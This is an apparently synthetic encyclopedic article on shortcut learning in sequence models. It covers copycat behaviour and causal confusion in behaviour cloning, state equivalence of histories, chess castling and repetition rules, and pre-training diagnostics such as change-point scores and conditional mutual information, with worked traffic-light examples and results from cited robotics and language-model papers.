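# Shortcut learning in sequence models: relying on the history instead of the current state

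## What the state is, and when the past is a shortcut

Shortcut learning in sequence models is the tendency to predict the next action or symbol from features of the past that correlate with the right answer in the training data, rather than from the present situation, which determines the answer. It occurs in driving systems and robots that learn from human demonstrations, in language models, and in models that learn board games from lists of moves. Such a model can score almost perfectly on recorded data and fail as soon as it has to act. Roboticists mostly call the problem "causal confusion" or "copycat behaviour", and *Workspace Models* (Dashora, Chen and colleagues, 2026) connects both terms to the wider research on shortcuts in neural networks.

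### Learning to continue a record

An autoregressive model produces a sequence one item at a time, and each new item depends on the items before it. The items are tokens (words or pieces of words) in a language model, and may be moves in a chess model. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) distinguishes two procedures that people often conflate. When the model is used, it receives a problem and its own earlier outputs, and produces the next token from them. During training, it receives the correct earlier tokens from the data, even if it would have produced different ones, and the training procedure raises the probability it gives to the next correct token. This kind of training is called teacher forcing.

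A policy is a model that chooses actions based on its input. The simplest way to obtain one from human examples is behaviour cloning, in which someone records an expert driving a car or steering a robot arm, and supervised learning trains the policy to predict the expert's action at each recorded step. Many robot policies predict a block of several future actions at once, called an action chunk. The input may be only the latest camera image, or it may include the history, which is the sequence of earlier observations, actions or tokens. As in teacher forcing, the history used in training comes from the recorded data. At step 50, the policy receives what the expert saw and did during the first 49 steps, not the consequences of its own choices.

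Those consequences appear during a rollout, which is a trajectory that a model produces by acting on its own outputs. If an expert driver always keeps to the middle of the lane, the recordings don't show how to get back from the kerb, so a policy that drifts a little soon receives images unlike any in its training data. A difference between the inputs a model trained on and those it receives in use is called distribution shift. For language models, *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) uses the term "exposure bias" for the mismatch between the correct prefixes used in training and the model's own, possibly mistaken, prefixes afterwards.

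Small errors add up under these conditions. Bachmann and Nagarajan calculate that an error rate of one per cent per token gives an 86 per cent chance of at least one error within 200 tokens. But the calculation applies to a model that has learned a sound rule and occasionally fails to follow it. A model that relies on the history instead of the state has learned a different rule, and its error rate on correct prefixes may not reveal this.

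### The car at the traffic light

*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a car waiting at a red light. Suppose the recording has 100 steps, and at each step the expert either brakes or drives. The expert brakes until the light turns green and then drives for the rest of the recording, so the action changes exactly once.

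Suppose a policy ignores the light and repeats the previous action. The first step has no previous action, which leaves 99 predictions. The policy gets 98 of them right and misses only the step where the expert switched from braking to driving, which is the only step where the policy had to respond to the light. In a rollout, though, the previous action is the policy's own. The car brakes at the start, so it keeps braking even after the light turns green.

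A copycat policy mostly repeats, or extrapolates from, the previous action. It does not need an explicit record of that action, because two successive camera frames show whether the car has moved. Wen and colleagues propose that the fault arises when the expert's actions are strongly correlated over time and the observation history makes past actions easy to recover. Like the car that never starts, some policies they observed in a simulated running task never moved from their resting position.

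Testing the copycat policy on new recordings doesn't expose the shortcut. If another expert waits at another red light, that recording also contains one change of action in 100 steps, and the policy again scores 98 out of 99. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes the same pattern across many kinds of neural network, and defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. In its toy example, a network is trained to tell stars from moons on images where the stars always appear at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network learned the locations, so it classified new images with the same arrangement correctly but did no better than chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere. In real photographs, cows mostly stand on grass, so a network can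 learn to detect grass and then miss a cow on a beach.

The important distinction in their account is between test data from the same distribution as the training data and test data that differ from it systematically. Shape, location and the number of white pixels all separate the stars from the moons in the original images, so more images of that kind cannot show which of them the network uses. The previous action at the traffic light plays the same role as location in this example. A classifier that uses grass to recognize cows fails only when someone gives it a photo such as a cow on a beach, but a copycat policy causes its own distribution shift because its actions determine the histories it receives next.

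### When two histories lead to the same state

Geirhos and colleagues concede that the "intended" solution to a task is in the eye of the beholder. For sequences it is possible to be more exact. The state is everything about the present situation that bears on the right next action; for anyone who has it, the past adds nothing. This becomes a usable criterion through a comparison of histories. Two histories lead to the same state if the right answers after both are the same now and remain the same whatever happens next:

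$$h \sim h' \quad \text{if and only if} \quad A(hc) = A(h'c) \ \text{ for every continuation } c.$$

Here $h$ and $h'$ are histories, $hc$ is $h$ followed by further items $c$, and $A$ gives the set of correct next answers. The continuation $c$ may be empty, so the answers must agree immediately as well as later. A state is the set of all histories related to each other in this way. The idea comes from the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a 1957 result in formal language theory.

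The state can be much smaller than the history. Suppose a model reads a binary number digit by digit and has to report after each digit whether the number so far is divisible by three. The numbers 10 (two) and 101 (five) both leave a remainder of two, so if the same digits follow each, the correct reports will always match. The state is therefore the remainder, which has only three possible values however long the number grows.

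The words "every continuation" matter because two different states can allow the same next moves. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a game in which players drop discs into a grid with seven columns until the whole board is full. A column is a legal move as long as it has room, and the state is the number of discs in each column. With 1,000 rows, a model that gives all seven columns equal probability at every turn carries no information about the board, yet it predicts a legal move in more than 99 per cent of states. Even very different boards allow the same seven moves until a column fills up. The paper uses this reasoning to build metrics for models trained on sequences.

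When the future is uncertain, probabilities replace the set of correct answers. *Computational Mechanics*, a theoretical work on patterns in random processes, treats all histories in the same state as equivalent for predicting the future, and proves that no grouping of histories predicts better than the complete past. The complete past is therefore always sufficient, and the question is how much of it a predictor can forget without predicting worse. A policy's actions also affect what it observes later, so *Predictive Holonomy and Minimal Completion of Coarse Dynamics* (2026) counts two histories as equivalent only if they give the same probabilities to future observations under every possible sequence of future actions. It proves that this is the coarsest grouping that preserves all these predictions.

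A history shortcut is a learned dependence on a feature of the history that predicts the right action in the training data but is not part of the state. The feature that the model uses in place of the state is called the surrogate. A shortcut can make a model's predictions differ between two histories that lead to the same state. *BPP* (Mark, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on robots with memory, describes a robot that has to add two spoons of sugar to a coffee. The robot might do this smoothly, or it might miss the spoon several times first. Once the same amount of sugar is in the cup, the state and the right action are the same in both cases, but a policy that decides by the time elapsed treats them differently. A shortcut can also make a model ignore a difference between two states, as when the copycat policy brakes at green just as it braked at red. A history swap test checks for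 such faults by holding the current state fixed, replacing the history, and recording whether the action changes and whether it should.

Whether a model's use of the history is a shortcut depends on what counts as a right answer, because that determines what belongs to the state. The players' skill is irrelevant to a model meant to predict legal chess moves, but it is part of the state for a model meant to predict a particular person's next move, since an early blunder is evidence about what that person will play. Also, when several actions are equally right, a model that chooses a different one after a different history is not necessarily making an error.

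The comparison also has to include histories that the training data lack. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-task Recurrence*, train transformers (the type of network behind most language models) on number sequences that follow a fixed rule. In one rule, each term is the sum of the previous three, modulo a prime number, so the state is the last three terms. The same sequences also obey $q_t = 2q_{t-1} - q_{t-4}$, which needs only two terms but reaches one step further back. On sequences that follow the rule, the two formulas agree from the fifth term onward. The two-term formula cannot produce the fourth term because there is no term four places before it. If someone overwrites $q_{t-4}$ and leaves the last three terms alone, the right answer stays the same but the output of the two-term formula changes. Chen and colleagues find that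 transformers readily learn such formulas when they reach only slightly further back than the original rule.

### How much of the state the input shows

Whether a policy should use its history depends on what the current input contains. A half-finished Sudoku shows the entire state, so the order in which the solver filled the squares doesn't affect what can go in the next one. *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (2026) studies language models trained on Sudoku, Futoshiki (a number grid with inequality signs) and Sokoban (a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets). These models normally receive the current state along with all earlier states and actions. With the current state alone, they reached 39.2 per cent on Sudoku, 26.6 per cent on Futoshiki and 3.1 per cent on Sokoban. With only the earlier states and actions, they reached 0 per cent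 on Sudoku and Futoshiki and 1.7 per cent on Sokoban.

The paper concludes that the models rely mainly on the current state. This seems right for Sudoku and Futoshiki, but the Sokoban figures are too close together to show much. The test is also harsher than it looks, because the models could have worked out the current state from the previous state and the last action. They did not, at least when the input was in an unfamiliar format. The unfamiliar format may also explain part of the accuracy the models lost when given only the current state.

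Training can create a dependence on history that the task may not require. *WorldToken* (2026), a study of robots that learn by imitation, found that shortening the history from ten timesteps to one or two at evaluation lowered the success rate of all 50 policies it reports. Policies trained with the shorter histories from the start recovered much of the loss. The policies trained with ten timesteps had therefore come to depend on history that was largely unnecessary. This doesn't prove that they had learned a shortcut, since a few extra frames can also provide useful information about speed or compensate for a noisy image.

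Many tasks hide part of the state and so require memory. A single frame from a car's camera does not show how fast the vehicle in front is moving. In *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It* (Zhang, Xiang and Chen, 2026), a robot must return a block to the tray it came from, but both trays are empty and the camera image is the same whichever tray is correct. These are two states by the definition above, because they require different actions, and the robot can distinguish them only by using the past. Mark and colleagues have a simulated robot put two lemons into a bowl, where each lemon vanishes from view, and then press a button. In another of their tasks, the robot types the password 1112134 on keys that change places between episodes. After pressing 1, it should press 1, 2 or 3 next, depending on how many digits it has already entered. That count is part of the state,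 and the last action alone does not determine it.

Removing the history is therefore not a general cure, although it is close to current practice. Dashora and colleagues note that today's large robot policies receive a single observation or a short run of them, because long histories expose a policy to accidental correlations. In their own small experiment, an agent on a line must go to +1 or −1 and receives the goal only once, at a random moment. A policy with the full history has all the information it needs, but its success rate fell as the episodes grew longer, and adding demonstrations seemed to stop helping. The agent has to remember only one frame, and any of the many others may correlate with the expert's actions by accident.

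In a third kind of task, the model sees only the moves. A chess model trained on written games never receives a board, so it has to compute the position from the moves. Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021), in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, trained language models this way, using two tokens for an ordinary move: the square a piece leaves and the square it reaches. They note that chess is Markovian, meaning that the future depends on the present position and not on the route to it, but their model relied on the whole game. When they limited its attention to the latest 50 tokens, or about 25 moves, its accuracy at choosing a legal destination for a piece fell from 92.9 to 86.0 per cent after training on 50,000 games. After training on 200,000 games, the fall was smaller, from 97.7 to 95.8 per cent.

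Chess is Markovian in its positions, but the model's input is a list of moves, and a bishop that has stood on its square since the opening appears only in the early tokens. Long memory is therefore the legitimate way to recover the state. A shortcut would be, for example, relying on where pieces usually stand in human games. *Chess-World-Model* (Walker and Lyons, 2026) also tests its models on games of random legal moves to check for this.

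### The board is not the whole state of a chess game

Chess also shows that the visible scene may not be the whole state. Suppose White's king and rook are on their starting squares with nothing between them. The board alone doesn't show whether White may castle, a joint move of king and rook. Under the Laws of Chess of the international federation, FIDE (2022), a player loses the right to castle once the king has moved, and loses it with any rook that has moved. A king that moved and came back looks the same as one that never moved. For this reason, FEN, the standard one-line notation for chess positions, lists castling rights separately from the pieces, as *An Algorithm for Automatically Updating a Forsyth-Edwards Notation String* (2020) points out.

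The en passant rule has the same effect over a shorter time. When a pawn advances two squares and lands beside an enemy pawn, the enemy pawn may capture it as if it had advanced only one, but only on the next move. If the pawn had reached the same square in two separate moves, the board would be identical but the capture would be illegal.

Walker and Lyons therefore describe a chess state with 75 labels. Sixty-four give the contents of the squares, and the other eleven record whose turn it is, castling rights, en passant, and two counters. One counter, the halfmove clock, counts the moves since the last capture or pawn move, and draw rules depend on it. The other, the move number, is part of the formal description of a position but not part of the state under the equivalence definition, because no legal move depends on it. A model whose predictions of legal moves varied with the move number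 alone would have a history shortcut.

Walker and Lyons acknowledge that even 75 labels leave something out. Under FIDE's *Article 9*, a player may claim a draw when the same position occurs for the third time, and the game is drawn automatically at the fifth. Positions count as the same only if the same player is to move, the same pieces stand on the same squares, and the possible moves are the same. This is close to the equivalence definition, with a lookahead of only one move. Applying the rule requires a tally of earlier positions, but not the full list of moves. No earlier position can recur after a capture or a pawn move, so the tally can then restart.

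The chess policy in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) receives only the current position, so it cannot detect a threefold repetition. As a workaround, a separate check sets a move's estimated chance of winning to 50 per cent if the move would complete a repetition. The policy still cannot plan ahead to avoid positions in which the opponent can force a repetition, because it has too little history. Using the past is therefore not in itself a mistake. Anyone who claims that a model has learned a shortcut has to identify the feature it uses and explain why that feature is not part of the state.

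### Common surrogates

A policy can easily learn to rely on the last action instead of the current state when experts do the same thing for long stretches, as at the traffic light. It can rely on the number of elapsed steps when demonstrations keep a steady pace. If the expert always finishes the second spoonful by step 200, the policy may stop at step 200 with one spoonful in the cup. The length of the input, as opposed to the elapsed time, can also correlate with the answer, since long lists of chess moves mostly come from games with few pieces left. Older tokens can substitute for recent ones, as in the two-term formula of Chen and colleagues. If a demonstrator always works in the same order, the place in the routine predicts the next action very well, so a robot may reach into a drawer because it has just pulled the handle, even though the drawer has stuck.

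## Measure how strongly the data reward copying the past

Before training a policy, a developer can estimate how much accuracy it could gain by copying the past, using only the recordings and a few predictors that take little compute to train. The developer should score each predictor on recordings it was not trained on. Each recording should go entirely into either the training set or the test set, because neighbouring steps of the same recording are almost identical.

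### Four scores to compute before training

The simplest predictor repeats the expert's last action. It needs no training, and at the traffic light it gets 98 of 99 predictions right. Steering angles and joint torques rarely repeat exactly, so the predictor's score for them is the average squared difference between successive actions.

The next step is to train a small network to predict the next action from past actions alone, without images. It picks up patterns that plain repetition misses, such as the regular swing of a walking robot's leg. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2021) use a two-layer network in *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning*, and the whole step took them less than 15 minutes even on their largest dataset. With little data, the network can memorise the action sequences, so they suggest cross-validation, which scores the network on data it wasn't trained on.

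The past-actions score is hard to interpret without the score of a predictor that receives only the current state. A simulator can often provide that state. With real recordings, people usually substitute the latest image and sensor readings, which may leave out part of the state. If this predictor does about as well as the past-actions network, copying past actions gives a policy little advantage.

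The last step is to recompute every score on the change points, which are the steps where the expert's action changes. Repeating the last action fails on all of them by construction. Continuous actions change slightly at every step, so the 2021 paper uses the error of the past-actions network instead:

$$e_t = \big(\psi(a_{t-1}, a_{t-2}, \dots) - a_t\big)^2$$

Here $a_t$ is the expert's action at step $t$ and $\psi$ is the past-actions network. The steps with the largest error $e_t$ count as change points. The error is small when a leg swings in rhythm and large when a driver suddenly brakes.

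The table below gives scores for an invented set of driving recordings with 1,000 predictions, in which the expert switches between braking and driving 20 times.

| Predictor | All 1,000 steps | 20 change points | 980 other steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the last action | 98.0% | 0% | 100% |
| Past actions only | 98.1% | 15% | 99.8% |
| Current image only | 95.0% | 90% | 95.1% |
| Current image and history | 98.5% | 30% | 99.9% |

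The predictor with both image and history has the highest average accuracy, but it misses 14 of the 20 switches, while the image-only predictor misses two. Those 12 extra misses lower average accuracy by only 1.2 percentage points, and using the history avoids 47 errors on the other steps.

In 2021, Wen and colleagues used this kind of arithmetic to estimate when training favours copying. If copying has an error of one at each change point and zero elsewhere, its average error is the fraction of change points. Training will favour copying over the policy that performs the task best whenever that policy has a higher average error on the recordings. In the invented example, if the image-only predictor is the better driver, training still favours copying, because copying has an error of 2 per cent and the predictor 5 per cent. Smoother actions favour copying by making change points rarer, and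 cluttered images or noisy demonstrations favour it by making the better policy harder to fit. Wen and colleagues concede that the argument isn't rigorous, since some other policy might both predict better than copying and act well.

The same paper reports real scores from CARLA, a driving simulator, for a policy that receives only the current observation and one that also receives earlier frames. The observation includes the car's speed in one version of the comparison but not in the other. The figures are prediction errors on held-out data, in hundredths. About a tenth of the frames count as change points.

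| Input | All frames | Change points | Other frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed shown, current observation | 1.464 | 4.222 | 1.157 |
| Speed shown, with history | 1.395 | 4.808 | 1.016 |
| Speed hidden, current observation | 4.989 | 11.059 | 4.316 |
| Speed hidden, with history | 2.055 | 7.588 | 1.441 |

When the policy can see its speed, adding the history lowers the average error by 5 per cent but raises the error at change points by 14 per cent, the same pattern as in the invented table. When the speed is hidden, adding the history lowers the error everywhere, by almost a third at change points, because it supplies part of the state that a single image lacks. The expert's actions are the same in both versions, so the first two scores would not have distinguished them.

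### What the history adds once the state is known

The quantity behind these comparisons is conditional mutual information, which measures how much the history says about the expert's action to someone who already knows the state:

$$I(a_t; h_t \mid s_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{p(a_t \mid s_t, h_t)}{p(a_t \mid s_t)}\right]$$

Here $h_t$ is the history, $s_t$ is the state, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the data. The unit is the bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The quantity is zero exactly when, given the state, the history does not change the probabilities of the expert's actions. One can estimate it by training one predictor on the state and another on the state and history, then subtracting the second's average log loss from the first's. The past-actions network alone measures the overall dependence between past and present actions, whether or not the state accounts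 for it.

Suppose a traffic light is red half the time, the expert always obeys it, and each action matches the previous one in 98 per cent of steps. If a predictor can see the light, the previous action adds no information. Now suppose a lorry hides the light from the camera but not from the expert. The image leaves one bit of uncertainty about the expert's action, and the previous action removes 0.86 bits of it. In both cases, the light causes each action, and the previous action does not cause the current one. The previous action can help prediction only as evidence about the light.

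Until a network learns to recognise the light, it is in much the same position as if a lorry were blocking the view. The previous action can therefore help it early in training even if the image shows everything. For the same reason, the estimate depends on the predictor, and a weak image network will make the history look more informative than it is.

Past actions affect later ones by changing the state, for instance by stopping the car, but $s_t$ already includes that influence. The remaining dependence can be positive even when the full state is known, because people have habits. A demonstrator who moves quickly at the start of a recording will probably move quickly later, so past speeds help predict the next one even if a slower movement would be equally correct.

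Chuang, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction*, instead ask how much a network's memory of the observations helps predict the next action once the previous action is known. They show that predicting the change in action, $a_t - a_{t-1}$, is a practical way to increase this quantity. The change is also a useful target for scoring. Repeating the last action is the same as always predicting zero change, so a predictor must beat that baseline to show that it has learned more than copying.

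### The two conditions for a copycat

The first two scores test only one of the two conditions that Wen and colleagues proposed in 2020 for copycat policies, which is that the expert's successive actions are correlated. The other condition is that the policy can recover past actions from its observations, and one can test this by training a network to predict the *previous* action from those observations. A language model whose input lists its earlier moves or tool calls doesn't need to recover them.

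In a simulated hopping task with two frames as input, the 2020 paper trained a small network to recover the previous action from the current action and the cloned policy's internal features. Its error was 0.38 thousandths, compared with 5.00 thousandths when it had only the current action. The policy's features therefore contained much information about the previous action that the current action did not. A single observation can also reveal the previous action, for example through a speed reading, so the test is worth running on the current observation alone.

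The strength of the correlation depends partly on the sampling rate. If the traffic-light recording lasts 100 seconds and has ten steps per second instead of one, repeating the last action is right 998 times out of 999, even though the driver behaves the same way. Pertsch, Stachowicz and colleagues (2025) demonstrate the effect on training in *FAST*. They gave a small transformer four random points and had it predict the smooth curve through them, one value at a time, with each value sorted into one of 256 bins. They sampled the same curves at rates from 25 to 800 steps per curve. The prediction error rose steeply with the sampling rate, until the model copied the first value along the whole curve.

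Their explanation is that shorter time steps leave less change between consecutive values, so the information each new value adds to the earlier ones approaches zero, leaving little to learn from. A repetition score is therefore hard to interpret without the sampling rate, and scores from two datasets are comparable only at similar rates.

### Cloned policies are more predictable than their experts

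The same kind of past-actions network can also be used to test a finished policy. If a policy copies, its actions should be easier to predict from its past actions than the expert's actions are from the expert's past actions. Wen and colleagues measured this on six simulated control tasks: walking or running (Ant, Humanoid, Walker2d and HalfCheetah), hopping (Hopper), and reaching for a target with an arm (Reacher). The experts had learned by trial and error with access to the full state. The cloned policies received two successive frames that contained joint positions but no velocities or external forces.

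For each expert and each cloned policy, the researchers trained a two-layer network to predict the next action from the previous nine, and measured its mean squared error on held-out trajectories. The table gives the results for five tasks. The last column shows the cloned policy's reward as a share of the expert's, calculated from the rewards in the paper. Reacher has no entry there because its rewards are negative.

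| Task (unit of error) | Expert | Cloned policy | Expert's error ÷ cloned policy's | Share of expert's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid (tenths) | 6.93 | 0.18 | 38.5 | 11% |
| Hopper (thousandths) | 8.60 | 1.07 | 8.0 | 16% |
| Walker2d (hundredths) | 2.47 | 0.46 | 5.4 | 24% |
| Reacher (hundred-thousandths) | 1.46 | 0.32 | 4.6 | – |
| HalfCheetah (hundredths) | 9.81 | 2.97 | 3.3 | 61% |

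The cloned policy was also more predictable than the expert on Ant, where it earned 75 per cent of the expert's reward. The paper plots the logarithm of the error ratio against the share of the expert's reward, and shows that the more predictable a policy is relative to its expert, the smaller that share. In one sequence of frames, a walking robot falls because its right knee keeps repeating the previous action and stays extended when it should bend.

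The excess predictability is clear because it appears in all six tasks. The evidence linking it to reward is weaker, because it comes from a handful of tasks that differ in many other ways. For example, a humanoid is harder to control than a cheetah, whether or not the policy copies. Poor performance could also cause the predictability, since a robot that is stuck produces very predictable actions, whatever made it get stuck. Excess predictability also doesn't mean that the policy would do better without its history. In five of the six tasks, policies with two frames got more reward than policies with one, and on HalfCheetah the reward rose from −38 to 820.

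Wen and colleagues (2021) repeated the measurement with camera images and found a difference in the same direction. In CARLA, the expert's error was 1.602 hundredths, compared with 0.966 for the cloned policy with history when it could see its speed and 0.741 when it could not.

Seo, Hwang and colleagues object in *Regularized Behavior Cloning for Blocking the Leakage of Past Action Information* that this measure isn't based on conditional independence. Under their criterion, the policy's current action should carry no further information about the expert's previous action once the expert's current action is known. For example, if the policy's errors on steps where the expert brakes depend on whether the expert was already braking one step earlier, the policy is using something specific to the past. This criterion compares policy and expert on the same recorded steps, so a robot that gets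 stuck during a rollout can't distort the result. But it doesn't condition on the state, and an imperfect policy could also violate it through a legitimate use of memory.

### Recent measurements on robots and language-model agents

The 2020 result does not carry over to every kind of policy. Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison in *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, using three simulated robot-arm tasks and predicting each action from the previous one alone. Regression policies, which output one best estimate of the action, were again more predictable than the demonstrators. Diffusion policies, which start from random noise and refine it into a block of actions, were less predictable, with ratios roughly 10 to 100 times below the demonstrators' level. Torne and colleagues conclude that diffusion policies make too little use of past actions.

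That conclusion may be too strong. A diffusion policy samples its actions at random, so its movements can be jerky even if it uses the past. In *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*, Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested the type of network that Torne and colleagues used and found that it performed badly, which suggests that part of the effect comes from weak policies.

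Agarwal and colleagues trained nearly 200 policies with different history lengths and amounts of data. With half the usual number of demonstrations, longer histories lowered success at pushing a T-shaped block and at fitting a square onto a peg. The drop was much smaller with twice the usual number, and longer histories did not lower success at lifting an object with any amount of data. Adding demonstrations of the same kind should leave the correlation between successive actions about the same, so the copying scores would barely change even though success changed a lot. The scores measure how strongly the data reward copying, but a policy may still learn something better. Agarwal and colleagues add that nobody has yet rigorously established how much causal confusion explains the failures of diffusion policies with long histories.

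Data from language-model agents can also be highly predictable. In *AutoTool*, Jia and Li (2025) recorded an agent working through simulated science experiments described in text. The 322 trajectories contain 6,014 tool calls, which are commands such as moving to a room or picking up an object. Without any history, the uncertainty about the next tool was 3.50 bits, equivalent to a choice among about 11 equally likely tools. Knowing the previous call reduced it to 2.52 bits, and knowing the previous two reduced it to 1.93, or about four tools. The second reduction may be somewhat overstated because about 20 tools form about 400 possible pairs, many of which will be rare.

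After a command to go somewhere, the agent's next command was to look around in 88.7 per cent of cases. A network trained on past actions would predict this well, although repeating the last command would fail. But looking around is probably the right action given the state, since an agent that has just entered a room doesn't yet know what is in it. Jia and Li did not condition on the state, because they aimed to save computation by skipping the language model when the next call is obvious. Their figures show that past calls predict the next one, but not whether a model trained on such data would have a shortcut to learn.

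### Surrogates that these scores miss

A network that receives nine past actions cannot detect every history shortcut. For example, the coffee-making robot that stops at step 200 relies on elapsed time, but nine identical stirring movements look the same at step 50 as at step 190. Each suspected surrogate needs its own baseline, such as a predictor that receives only the step number or only the length of the input. If the step number alone predicts when the expert stops, the data reward counting steps, even if past actions predict the stop poorly.

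The choice of change points can also hide a surrogate. If a demonstrator always pulls a drawer handle and then reaches inside, the past-actions network predicts the reach correctly, so its error stays low and the step doesn't count as a change point. But a stuck drawer would expose the shortcut at this very step. Counting every clear change of action, whether predictable or not, keeps such steps in the test. Steps can also be selected by mistake, since a random twitch in the demonstrator's hand produces a large prediction error. The 2021 paper warns that noisy action labels can look like change points, so it helps to watch a sample of the selected steps and check whether anything in the scene called for a new action.

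## Why a lower prediction error can produce a worse policy

The copycat policy at the traffic light got stuck because it ignored the light. A policy that sometimes misreads the light can get stuck in the same way, even if its probabilities use all the information in its observations.

### A waiting car and an imperfect view of the light

Suppose a driver waits at a red light that has a 1 per cent chance of turning green in each frame. The driver goes as soon as the light changes, and it stays green for the rest of the recording. The policy's inputs are whether the car was braking in the previous frame and a reading of the light that is wrong in a random 3 per cent of frames.

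If the car was braking in the previous frame of a recording, the light was red in that frame. The table shows what can happen next and the share of such frames in which each outcome occurs.

| Reading | Light turns green, expert goes | Light stays red, expert brakes | Chance that the expert goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0.01 × 0.97 = 0.0097 | 0.99 × 0.03 = 0.0297 | 24.6% |
| Red | 0.01 × 0.03 = 0.0003 | 0.99 × 0.97 = 0.9603 | 0.03% |

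The last column follows from Bayes' rule. For a green reading, it is

$$P(\text{go} \mid \text{green seen, was braking}) = \frac{0.0097}{0.0097 + 0.0297} \approx 0.25.$$

The reading of the light is right 97 per cent of the time, but the light changes so rarely that three out of four green readings while the car is braking are wrong. A calibrated model, meaning one whose probabilities match the frequencies in the data, puts the chance of going at 25 per cent in this case. If the policy always takes the likeliest action, it brakes. The car has then just braked again, so the result is the same in the next frame, and the car never leaves.

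The policy that never leaves predicts the recordings better than one that uses the reading alone. In a recording with 100 frames of waiting and 100 of driving, it makes only one wrong prediction, at the frame where the expert sets off, while the policy that uses the reading alone makes about six. That second policy would move forward briefly on about three of the red frames, but it would set off almost as soon as the light turned green.

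A policy can also sample its action from the model's probabilities. At a green light, it then sets off after about four frames on average. But it also responds to misreadings while the light is red, so it would set off too early in 43 per cent of waits.

The stuck car soon reaches a situation that no recording contains, in which a car keeps braking at a green light. The expert goes at once, so each wait includes only one frame in which the light is green and the car was braking just before. Giving the model more past readings doesn't help if its input also shows that the car was braking. In the recordings, a car that was braking one frame ago was still at a red light, so every earlier green reading must have been a mistake. After 50 green readings in a row, a perfectly calibrated model would still give only a 25 per cent chance of going. A real network's output would depend on how it extrapolates,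 because its training data contains nothing like this input. A model that received the past readings but no information about past actions would give a chance of about 92 per cent after only two green readings.

The example also shows how accurately the model must read the light. If the light changes with probability $p$ per frame and the model misreads it with probability $m$, going becomes the most likely action when $p(1-m) > (1-p)m$, which simplifies to $m < p$. The car starts moving only if the model misreads the light less often than the light changes, which here means in fewer than 1 per cent of frames. Doubling the frame rate halves $p$, so the model would then need a misreading rate below 0.5 per cent.

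### The previous action as a false cause

The best-known explanation for such failures is that the policy relies on something that accompanies the expert's action instead of what causes it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with a dashboard lamp that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A policy that sees the dashboard can learn to brake when the lamp is on. With the dashboard masked, the same network has to learn to brake for pedestrians.

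"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" uses a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects. The observation at time $t$ consists of variables $X_1^t, \dots, X_n^t$. Some of these, such as the presence of a pedestrian, have an arrow to the expert's action $A^t$. The others, such as a lamp that lights when the driver brakes, have no such arrow and are called "nuisance variables". The previous observation and action, $Z^t = [X^{t-1}, A^{t-1}]$, influence all the current variables. If a pedestrian in the last frame made the driver brake, the braking lit the lamp, and the pedestrian is probably still there, making the driver brake again. The lamp and the braking are therefore correlated in the recordings, although no arrow connects them. In a rollout, the policy's own actions control the lamp, so this correlation may no longer hold.

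An intervention, such as switching the lamp on or off and watching whether the driver reacts, would expose the false cause. De Haan and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, a model that correctly predicts the expert's reaction to every such intervention must have the correct causal graph.

Recordings alone may not reveal those arrows. The researchers tried a standard statistical test on MountainCar, a task in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The two variables that determine the expert's action shared 0.377 and 0.707 bits of information with it, and the previous action, which the researchers had added to the input, shared 0.654. The test then estimates how much information each variable adds once $Z^t$ is known. These estimates were only 0.013, 0.019 and 0.027 bits, which would suggest that none of the three is a cause. The test fails because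 the car's physics is deterministic, so the previous state and action already determine the current state. The previous action is part of $Z^t$, so the true amount it adds is zero, and the estimate of 0.027 is error.

Their main experiments added the previous action to the input of five tasks. In MountainCar and Hopper, a simulated hopping task, it was an extra number in the input. In the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown, it was a digit drawn in the corner of the screen. The comparison policies had the same kind of network and learned from the same demonstrations, but received random noise instead of the extra number, or the game image without the digit. Their rewards approached the expert's as the number of demonstrations increased. The policies given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. In Pong, the policy with the digit had a lower error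 on held-out demonstrations than the policy without it, but earned less reward when it played.

To find the false cause, the researchers then trained a network that could act on any subset of its input variables, ran it with different subsets, and used the rewards to work out which variables to keep. In MountainCar and Hopper, this identified the true causes within tens of episodes and recovered most of the lost reward. In Pong and UpNDown, the policy came to perform as well as one that had never received the digit. In Enduro, it improved but still performed worse than that policy. Asking the expert what to do, instead of measuring rewards, helped in MountainCar and Hopper but not in the Atari games.

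De Haan and colleagues also cite a driving experiment by Wang and colleagues (2019) in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, in which nobody had deliberately added a false cause. A policy that received the car's past positions had a lower validation error than one without them (0.834 versus 0.989). But when driving, it covered little more than half the distance, needed more interventions (2.94 versus 1.30), and had more collisions (6.49 versus 3.38), although the collision counts varied widely.

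In the five tasks, the added input clearly made the policies worse, because policies without it did better. It is less clear that the policies with it failed because the input was not a cause of the expert's action. A feature that the policy's own actions control also creates a feedback loop, which might hurt performance whether or not the feature caused the expert's action.

### Feedback and three regimes of difficulty

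Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) defend this second view in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*. They object that the term "confounder" doesn't fit $Z^t$, because nothing in it is hidden. In these tasks the expert would react to a state the same way whether it arose naturally or an experimenter had set it up. A flexible enough model trained on unlimited recordings that cover every state would therefore recover the expert's behaviour without causal analysis. They attribute the failures to limited data or a model that cannot represent the expert, and say that feedback then amplifies the errors.

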